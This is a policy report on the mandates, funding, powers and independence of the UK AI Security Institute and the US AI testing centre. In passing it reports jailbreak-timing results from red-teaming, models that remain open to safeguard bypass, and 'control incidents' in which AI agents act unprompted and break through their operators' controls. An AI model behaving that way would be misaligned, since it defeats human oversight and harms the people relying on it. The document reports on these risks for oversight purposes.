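# Safety mandates for government AI institutes, and the organisations that oversee other high-consequence technologies

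## What government AI institutes do and what a safety mandate is

A government artificial intelligence (AI) institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems, studies how they could cause harm, and reports its findings to ministers and to the companies that build the systems. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Ten governments and blocs now belong to an international network of such bodies. India, which is not a member, also has an institute. Most institutes are small, and nearly all lack the power to order a company to do anything.

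Governments disagree about what AI institutes are for. Some want them to work only on safety, while others also want them to help domestic firms sell AI and help the rest of the economy adopt it. Similar disputes arose in nuclear power, aviation, offshore oil, submarines, spaceflight and medicines, where there are decades of results to examine.

### Origins

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to deal with frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park in November. In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments present said the particular danger came from frontier models, because people might misuse them or lose control of them and nobody fully understood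 what they could do. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as one type, a technical body inside government with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The paper argues that this narrow focus was an advantage, because ministries such as health and transport can deal with AI in their own sectors, but frontier models change so fast that a government needs a dedicated group of experts just to keep up. It also argues that having no regulatory powers spared the institutes a good deal of bureaucracy and political trouble.

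Critics objected that the institutes neglected both competitiveness and bias, and that they duplicated existing standards bodies. Another complaint was that the institutes were too close to industry. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises this as a fear of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The institutes are not regulators, but the concern still applies because an institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access to its models has a reason not to annoy the company.

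Araujo and colleagues also expected a second wave of institutes more interested in innovation, perhaps beginning with France or India. The shift came sooner, among institutes in the first wave. The American government re-established its institute in June 2025 as a centre for standards and innovation, and the British institute has replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security".

The international network also dropped "safety" from its name. Its ten members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks. They planned to work together on research, testing, guidance on interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. In December 2025 the British government announced,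 in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same members and Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the network's method but not its purpose, which may only reflect what the members could all agree on.

### Testing, research, standards and advice

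An institute's main work is testing AI models. In pre-deployment testing, it examines a model before the developer releases it. The British institute has tested whether models can help with cyberattacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could use to cause harm, or act on their own in ways that people would struggle to control. It has also tested how easily users can get past a model's safeguards.

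The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first joint guidance from the network's members on how to run such a test. The evaluator first decides what the test should establish and picks benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, to match. The evaluator then specifies the settings under which the model produces its answers and the rules for scoring them, so that results can be compared. The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance out of it. This matters a great deal for safety because a badly prompted model will look less dangerous than it is. The procedure ends with logs and a search for bugs. The French institute advises evaluators who are short of time to settle first which decision the result will inform and what result would change it.

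Government AI institutes also do research to support their testing. The British institute, for example, studies how to oversee AI systems that may not behave as intended, and it has worked on safety cases. A safety case is an operator's documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This shifts the burden of proof to the operator, while the outside body looks for flaws in the argument.

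The countries differ more on standards. The American institute sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that writes voluntary technical guidelines for industry, and the institute's own drafts covered topics such as how developers should manage the risk of misuse. Araujo and colleagues found that Japan's institute initially planned to examine and adopt other countries' evaluation methods, and had ruled out doing its own research and development. That may be changing, since the Japanese cabinet decided in July 2026 to expand the institute's capabilities substantially, according to Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*.

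Advising governments is the least visible function of these institutes and perhaps the one that justifies the expense, because ministers without engineers of their own have to take a company's word for what its model can do. The AI Security Institute says it exists to inform governments "so they can keep the public safe".

### The institutes at the end of 2026

The table lists nine of these bodies, of which the European Union's AI Office is the least typical. A 2024 comparison, cfg.eu's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, says the Office is not an AI safety institute, because the European Commission designed it around a law and gave it an institute's duties afterwards. India's entry is based on an encyclopedia article, *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, which describes a hub that divides projects among universities and firms.

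| Jurisdiction | Current name | Parent body | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None; access is voluntary |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | None; voluntary agreements |
| European Union | AI Office | European Commission | Enforces the EU's AI Act |
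| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Infocomm Media Development Authority | None |
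| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission | None |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None |

### What a safety mandate is

A safety mandate is a formal instruction that makes preventing harm from a technology an organisation's main purpose. A promotional mandate is a formal instruction to increase the development, sale or use of a technology. An organisation that holds both has a dual mandate.

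The American centre is an example of an institute instructed to promote AI. In March, NIST (2026) listed support for the "diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy" among the centre's focus areas, along with support for secure deployment. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's current tasks, which include evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks and representing American interests against burdensome foreign regulation.

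It isn't always clear whether a body has a dual mandate. The network's founding members wrote of driving responsible innovation and spreading the benefits of AI, and almost every public body says something similar. Such phrases don't create a dual mandate unless the body also has a task, a target or a budget for getting more of the technology built or used.

The mandate is also separate from four other choices that people often treat as part of it: where the body sits, what powers it has, who funds it, and who may publish its findings.

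The issue that comes up most often is where an institute sits in government. Structural separation means placing safety and promotion in different organisations with different heads and budgets. None of the first three institutes was fully separated in this way, since all of them sat under ministries that also look after industry or innovation. Japan's institute has a secretariat under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, and 12 ministries and agencies take part in its work (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). An institute's placement can also change while its written tasks stay the same. Two former American officials told the Associated Press that staff at the US centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Some critics fear that the White House could now mute the centre's findings, while others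 think that being closer to the president might bring it prominence and money.

A regulator is a public body that can make binding rules, issue licences, stop activities or impose fines. An evaluator tests and reports, but cannot by itself forbid anything. A government can have both, in separate bodies. A House of Commons committee has proposed this for Britain, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the evidence, and a new regulator could pause training or prohibit a release. Japan is also considering new powers for the state. Its present AI law only allows the state to investigate, guide and advise, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *AI法見直し* (2026). On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined amendments that would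 add penalties, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

Two arrangements from older industries place checking inside the organisation being overseen. Under delegation, a regulator uses the regulated firm's own staff to check compliance, usually because the firm has the engineers and the regulator doesn't. An independent technical authority is a group of engineers inside an organisation who own its technical requirements and do not answer to the managers of schedule and cost, which protects the organisation's own checks from deadline pressure.

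An institute's budget limits how much of its mandate it can carry out. The British institute has £66 million a year, and the government announced a further £120 million in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget according to the Associated Press. Congress sets the American sum annually, as cfg.eu pointed out, and a body that must ask for money every year has more to lose if it issues an unwelcome report than one with longer-term funding.

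Publication comes closest to what people usually mean by independence, which is the ability to reach and publish findings without the consent of those who gain or lose by them. The Associated Press reports that the American centre has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. It may not have stopped entirely, since NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August. Some secrecy is sensible. The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold test material on weapons and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. Independence depends on who decides to withhold a finding and whether that person has a stake in it.

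Britain's AI institute has a safety mandate but cannot compel companies to share their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) nevertheless calls it highly effective and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests. The paper also recounts a September 2026 Politico report that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. British access resumed after 17 days. The institute's mandate, which did not change during that time, gave it no way to shorten the wait.

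The European AI Office, by contrast, can enforce a law, but according to cfg.eu it has to balance safety against driving innovation and adoption. The Japan AI Safety Institute, in a comparison of how other governments organise the work, likewise describes the Commission as having one team that both runs the law and promotes the use of AI. So a government can give an institute enforcement powers without dedicating it to safety, or the reverse.

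### How to tell whether an arrangement worked

Four tests apply to all the bodies, old and new. A body worked if serious accidents became rarer, it detected hazards early, its findings stood despite pressure, and the delay it caused was tolerable.

Accidents are what everyone cares about, but they make poor data because they are rare and a raw count means little unless we know how much flying or drilling took place. AI doesn't yet have a settled unit of exposure like the flight hour. Early detection provides more data, but those counts need care too. The dozens of vulnerabilities that Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention come from the annual report of the institute's own parent department, and readers can't tell from a count how serious the flaws were or whether the developer would have found them anyway.

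Whether a body can withstand pressure is clearest in cases where a finding would cost somebody money or embarrass them. The relevant facts are whether the finding was made public, how late, and how much of it remained. A body that has never produced an unwelcome finding has not shown that it can withstand pressure, because it has not been tested. Any delay has to be weighed against what the body found in that time, and patients, passengers and shareholders will disagree about how much delay is tolerable.

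The accident test calls for the most caution, because most reforms in the older industries followed disasters. The years before such a reform include a catastrophe, so comparing them with the years after is misleading. Suppose serious accidents in an industry happen at random, once every ten years on average, and a government replaces the regulator after one of them. The chance of five years without a serious accident afterwards is about 61%, even if the new regulator does nothing. It would take about thirty such years before luck alone became an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% threshold.

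After a disaster, firms also grow cautious for a while, insurers raise their prices, and engineers fix the fault that killed people, whoever the regulator is. Comparing countries that used the same technology under different oversight bodies helps somewhat, though the countries differ in other ways too. Often the better evidence is the record of what inspectors knew, whom they told, and who overruled them in the years before the accident.

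## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute has the largest budget of any government body that tests advanced AI, but it has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests. It has a safety mandate, although it is part of a ministry that also promotes AI. Its record is the best evidence so far of what an evaluator can achieve by persuasion.

### A start-up inside government

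The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce and reported directly to the prime minister. He described it as a start-up inside government, a comparison that applied mostly to its hiring. He said the department had one full-time specialist in frontier AI when he arrived. To test models from OpenAI or Google, the taskforce needed people who might otherwise have worked there, so it recruited quickly from companies and universities, before ministers had settled on a permanent organisation.

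The institute still hires this way. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it had over a hundred technical staff. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* reports that they came from academia, AI safety organisations, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that many took a pay cut. They also sign strict non-disclosure agreements. According to the column, they talk privately about their concerns over new AI systems, and many want more government intervention. The agreements presumably make companies more willing to hand over unreleased models. But if ministers withheld an alarming result, the staff who produced it could not easily tell anyone.

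A prime minister can create a team like this in a few months because it needs no Act of Parliament. For the same reason, a successor can redirect or close it without Parliament's approval.

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which contains a warning described below, was published on the institute's website. The website still places the institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but Whitehall has been reorganising. Narayan gave his October speech for the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the Commons committee overseeing that department examined the institute this autumn. If the institute ends up in that department, its parent will be responsible for British business and trade as well as science.

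### The change of name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he argued that the change would match "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing". He said its staff would study whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it could undermine human control. They were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias, he said, because they were scientists and should not be politicians.

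The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, confirmed that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a new team, shared with the Home Office, to research criminal misuse such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change". That was probably true for most existing staff, whose research on weapons, hacking and loss of control continued.

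The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of AI, objected to the exclusion of bias. Its objection is strong, because a system that wrongly refuses people a loan or a benefit harms them, and such harm is better documented than AI-assisted bioterrorism. Kyle's remark about politicians is the best reply. Scientists can measure whether a model helps a novice with a dangerous procedure or treats two groups differently, but how much difference in treatment is acceptable is a political question. An institute that tried to answer it would antagonise people who had no objection to its work on weapons. This reply would be stronger if the government had given responsibility for bias to another body with similar technical skill.

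Another worry is that the government's pursuit of economic growth could conflict with the institute's safety work. On the day it renamed the institute, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on using AI to help the economy. The department was therefore seeking to work with a company whose models its own institute was testing. In the same announcement, the government promised that a revitalised institute would raise public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake across the economy".

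None of this gave the institute a dual mandate. The renaming narrowed its safety mandate, but nobody set it an adoption target or gave it money to promote anything. However, ministers had begun to justify safety work by its effect on AI adoption, and that reasoning offers little support to a scientist whose results would put customers off.

### How a model reaches the institute

No law obliges a developer to submit a model, so the institute starts by requesting access and negotiating the terms. The developer decides whether to agree, which version to provide and how long before release to provide it. The institute's staff then test the model and tell the developer about the weaknesses they find, so that it can fix them before the model is in wide use. The developer alone then decides whether to release the model. The institute usually publishes its results last, either in a report on one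 model or in a survey that pools results from many.

A developer that gives the institute access to one model can withhold the next. Anthropic gave the institute early access to Mythos, a model the company had at first restricted because of its hacking abilities, but did not provide the later Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the later model was available only to a set of American organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September 2026. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and credited "trusted relationships" with the developers.

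Those relationships also depended on Washington, as a White House request later that month showed. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from the institute. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, while others in the British government played down its importance. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This is a plausible reason for a short delay, but the institute still had to wait for the consent of a foreign government as well as the company's.

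Access returned in October after lobbying by Narayan, who also credited a meeting between King Charles, ministers and technology executives. Asked by a reporter how durable the arrangement was, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). But he was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models.

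### What the tests have found

The institute's broadest publication is its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of testing. The testers graded cyber security tasks by the skill a person would need to do them. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed, for the first time, a task that requires up to ten years of human experience. In software engineering, models could finish hour-long tasks more than 40% of the time, up from below 5% two years earlier. They also outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that they could not previously have done. Newer models have since surpassed the ones tested.

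The report's findings on safeguards are more mixed. The institute timed how long its red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weak points, took to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The time rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, which is a real obstacle for a casual troublemaker but a minor one for a hostile state. Every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass, as the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology acknowledges in its summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

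The department says the report is not intended to make policy recommendations. This restraint probably helps the institute get access to models, since a company can share one without expecting the institute to campaign against it. It also means somebody else has to decide how to respond to an alarming result, and British law does not currently assign that job to anyone.

The institute's tools are more widely used than its findings. It gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States. Shared software makes it easier for one country to check another's results, and people who have installed it can keep using it without relying on anyone's goodwill.

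### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They believed, though they were still highly uncertain, that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The letter was partly about companies using AI to build their next models. The directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

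Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and his office published all four pages that afternoon as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). This is considerable influence for an organisation with no powers. The head of government told Parliament about a concern its scientists could not prove, and he conveyed their uncertainty accurately.

The letter is weaker evidence of independence. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that Burnham asked the institute to publish it, and he did so while launching his own plan. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which humans keep control of AI. The warning helped him make that case. A better test would be a letter that embarrassed the prime minister, such as one saying that a company he had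 just persuaded to invest in Britain was about to release something dangerous. Nobody outside government knows whether the institute has ever written such a letter or, if it has, what happened to it.

### New money and a unit for incidents

The government awarded the institute £240 million in 2025, according to *Mint*'s column. The further £120 million in the Budget of October 2026 equals nearly two years' spending at the current rate. The Treasury said the extra money was for developing standards that guard against the risks of AI, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. Standards are a natural next step for a body that already writes tests. They also bring the institute closer to rule-making, because Parliament can later make a standard a legal requirement by referring to it in legislation.

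Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million, separate from the institute's funding, for a National Agentic Security Unit. The unit will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) go rogue. The unit should be separate from the institute because investigators may have to ask why a test before release missed something, and the institute should not have to judge its own testing. However, developers in Britain have no general duty to report such incidents, so the unit may learn of them from victims or newspapers.

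The same Budget included £140 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. It also supported a biosecurity laboratory that will look for medical defences against new pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million to the laboratory, and the government £100 million. The laboratory is separate from the institute and its purpose is hard to object to, but two of the companies the institute examines are now large donors to another government project. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the security measures as a way to give investors confidence and drive adoption, much as the announcement of the institute's new name did the year before.

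### Whether to give it powers

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In December 2025, a Labour supporter's article in LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, complained that the government had still not introduced a bill. It proposed banning the pursuit of superintelligence, or AI that is smarter than humans, and named the institute as the natural regulator because it already had the expertise.

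The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose members come from three parties, examined the institute in 2026 and wants a body other than the institute to be the regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the report it published in November, praises the institute's work as invaluable but explains that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or disclosure when something goes wrong. Voluntary cooperation also does not settle what happens if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

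According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the evidence, developers assured the committee that they would not release an unsafe model, but they apply different thresholds for what is unsafe, and each judges whether its own systems meet them. The committee therefore asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session, with a right of access to models and a regulator that could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims. It also wants the rules to apply while a company is still training a model and using it internally, because testing just before release comes too late to address the risks at those stages.

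Defenders of the present arrangement reply that with enforcement powers the institute would lose access and candour. A company that now lends a research partner an unreleased model might give an enforcement body only what the law required, and only after legal review. The law could require companies to hand over a copy of a model, but compelling engineers to explain informally where they think the weak points are is much harder.

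The committee's design partly meets this objection by keeping the institute as a scientific adviser and giving the powers to another body. But companies will still be guarded with the institute if they expect its findings to go straight to the regulator. Parliament would have to decide which findings the institute must pass on, and these would surely include any finding of serious danger, so companies seem likely to be somewhat less candid. However, the White House's request showed that trust did not protect access either, and Anthropic had already withheld a model when it had no British regulator to fear.

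British powers would also have limits. The committee notes that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers. That would give it real leverage, but a company could still train the model elsewhere. If the US government told a developer to withhold a model and the British government told it to hand the model over, British customers would probably get the model late.

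Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems for paying clients, by sharing its tools and helping to set the requirements for certifying those firms. The government has estimated that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They accept that the role would go beyond the institute's current remit and need a deliberate political decision. It would also make the institute responsible for promoting the growth of inspection firms. Although these firms would sell inspections rather than AI, the institute would find it awkward to announce that their inspections were inadequate.

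The government has not adopted any of these proposals. Narayan said in October that it would "legislate wherever necessary", and Burnham has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, as Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports. But the statement 10 Downing Street issued after he appeared before MPs includes no bill on frontier AI. In it, the government asks the companies to be transparent, offers them the institute's help with evaluation, and announces a cabinet committee on AI chaired by Burnham.

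The only bill the statement names, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. A hospital attacked by an AI agent would have to report it, but the bill, as the statement describes it, would not require the company that built the agent to do the same.

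## The United States centre for testing AI models

The American centre does much the same work as the British institute, but with less money and less stability. Congress has never established it in law, so the president and his commerce secretary can change its name, tasks and leadership. They changed all three between June 2025 and October 2026.

### Three names

President Joe Biden's administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, the standards agency. It started with $10 million, and Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024, according to EA Crux Project's online reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. Leading AI companies volunteered to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines. The institute still had a clear safety mandate at this stage.

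Howard Lutnick, President Donald Trump's commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, his department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", although the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone. The statement also said the new centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI while keeping it secure. This gives the centre a dual mandate, or something very close to one, because it has to enhance the products it evaluates.

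The new mission statement made the centre "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. Purdue University's partner page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, preserves that wording. NIST's current statement opens with the same sentence, but with "SI" in place of "AI". Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and on 29 September 2026 he signed an executive order promoting it. The order describes today's frontier systems as the start of "a new era of Super Intelligence", according to *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), a report by the conservative news site RedState. Within two weeks, the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Little except the vocabulary seems to have changed this time,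 whereas Lutnick had given the centre a new purpose in 2025.

Under its present mission, the centre must concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and weapons. It must also search adversaries' systems for backdoors, assess the state of international competition and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The mission does not include loss of human control, which the British institute studies. In March 2026 NIST listed the centre's five focus areas, with adoption at home first, adoption of American AI abroad second and secure deployment fourth. The order of items on a slide may mean nothing, but it seems unlikely that the AI Safety Institute would have drawn up that list.

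Even so, two people familiar with the centre said in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had earlier led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

### Tests that few people act on

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, because safeguards that block answers about pathogens also make it hard to test the model's knowledge of them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for classified testing. In the same announcement, NIST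 added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that had agreed to cooperate. The centre had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions.

This work may have had little influence on anyone with the power to act on it. When the administration restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Commerce Department formally made the decision, using export controls. The centre is part of that department and seems to have tested a model only days earlier. But according to Transformer, the outcome resulted from a struggle among people who could influence the president, and the evaluations mattered little.

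Transformer also compared the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. In them, the companies credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with finding none. The comparison may be unfair to the centre, because a company probably could not publicly describe a flaw that the government found in classified testing.

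Money must explain part of the difference, because the British budget is several times larger. Congress still gives the centre only $10 million, the amount its predecessor started with. A loan from a federal technology fund brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The hacking abilities of Mythos disrupted the administration's hands-off approach to AI. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI security, directing federal agencies to design a framework that lets developers give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using the framework for compulsory licences, preclearance or permits, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

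The 30 days come before other partners get the model, so the American government gets it first. This is consistent with the White House's September request about the British institute.

The administration reportedly finished the framework on time in the summer but did not say what was in it or when companies would start using it. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies over the secrecy, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check what the government tests for, or what it does when a model performs badly.

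It is also unclear how free a developer is to refuse. The government had already forced Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. Companies will remember this when deciding whether to volunteer their next model. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, complaining that its approach was "ad hoc and unpredictable", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They feared that customers who could lose an American model overnight would choose a Chinese one, and they asked for a process set out in law.

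The order also confused some officials, who thought it had told a new group to do work the centre was already doing, according to unnamed people quoted in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The same people said that OpenAI had lobbied to preserve the centre's power. OpenAI may simply respect the centre's technical work, which it has praised in public. It would also have reason to prefer a familiar civilian tester with no powers to a security agency that might delay a release.

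### A four-day director and the missing reports

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over the centre, but the White House removed him after four days. Unnamed officials attributed the dismissal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, though that explanation is less well established than the dismissal itself. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

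The announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website in May. The unnamed people in the Hindustan Times story also said that in June, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented Trump's order. They said the centre was still evaluating models internally. Congress raised questions in August, but on 8 November ABC News still described publication as stopped.

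There have been exceptions. On 17 July NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. NIST found that the model may be harder to hijack or jailbreak than similar Chinese models, though people who run such a model on their own computers can get round its safeguards. Six days later NIST released a joint study with the British institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its tests measured how well Kimi K3, also a Chinese model, could turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack.

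The assessments published after the June instruction were of Chinese models, so the halt seems to apply mainly to American ones. Officials could defend this on security grounds, because a detailed report on an American model's hacking skills would interest foreign governments, but security is a weak reason for withholding the mere fact that a model failed a test. The halt also spares American companies embarrassment, and no public evidence shows which reason mattered more.

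The centre still publishes guidance. On 16 October it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. They cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions without being instructed to and breaks through its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of the trouble in these incidents, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident somebody attacks a computer system. The agencies don't count cases where an outsider has tricked an agent with a hidden prompt, because they treat the prompt as an instruction.

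In voluntary guidance, NIST, the NSA and CISA advise companies to assume that their agents will find any gap in the controls, and to start or resume training only when senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. The agencies ask companies to report incidents and near misses to the centre and to the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If companies comply, the centre could learn of hazards before they cause accidents, though a company can choose not to report an embarrassing near miss. The guidance shows that the centre's staff are working on loss of control even though their mission statement doesn't mention it.

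### Closer to the president

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and that a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. The Associated Press report on the informal reporting line followed in November.

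All of this comes from unnamed sources. The October report relied on serving officials and the November one on two former officials. Their accounts are consistent with each other and with the June report that Cairncross wanted more say over evaluations. The accounts may not be fully independent, since officials often talk to more than one reporter. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

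The dispute over Mythos supports those who think closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money, because the centre had the technical knowledge but people close to the president made the decision. The British institute is also linked to its head of government, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. But the critics who expect muted findings could also be right, because staff in the White House might get officials to listen to a worrying result but be unable to publish it.

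A reporting line to particular officials is also easily disrupted. In November the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. Any staff who had moved to work for him got a new boss within weeks.

Trump's other autumn initiatives give the centre no obvious role. On 29 September, he and technology executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company monitors its own models, has an internal team check that the controls work, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoints a board committee to receive the reports. A company could presumably ask the centre to be its evaluator, but the accord doesn't require this. The administration has not said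 how it will monitor compliance.

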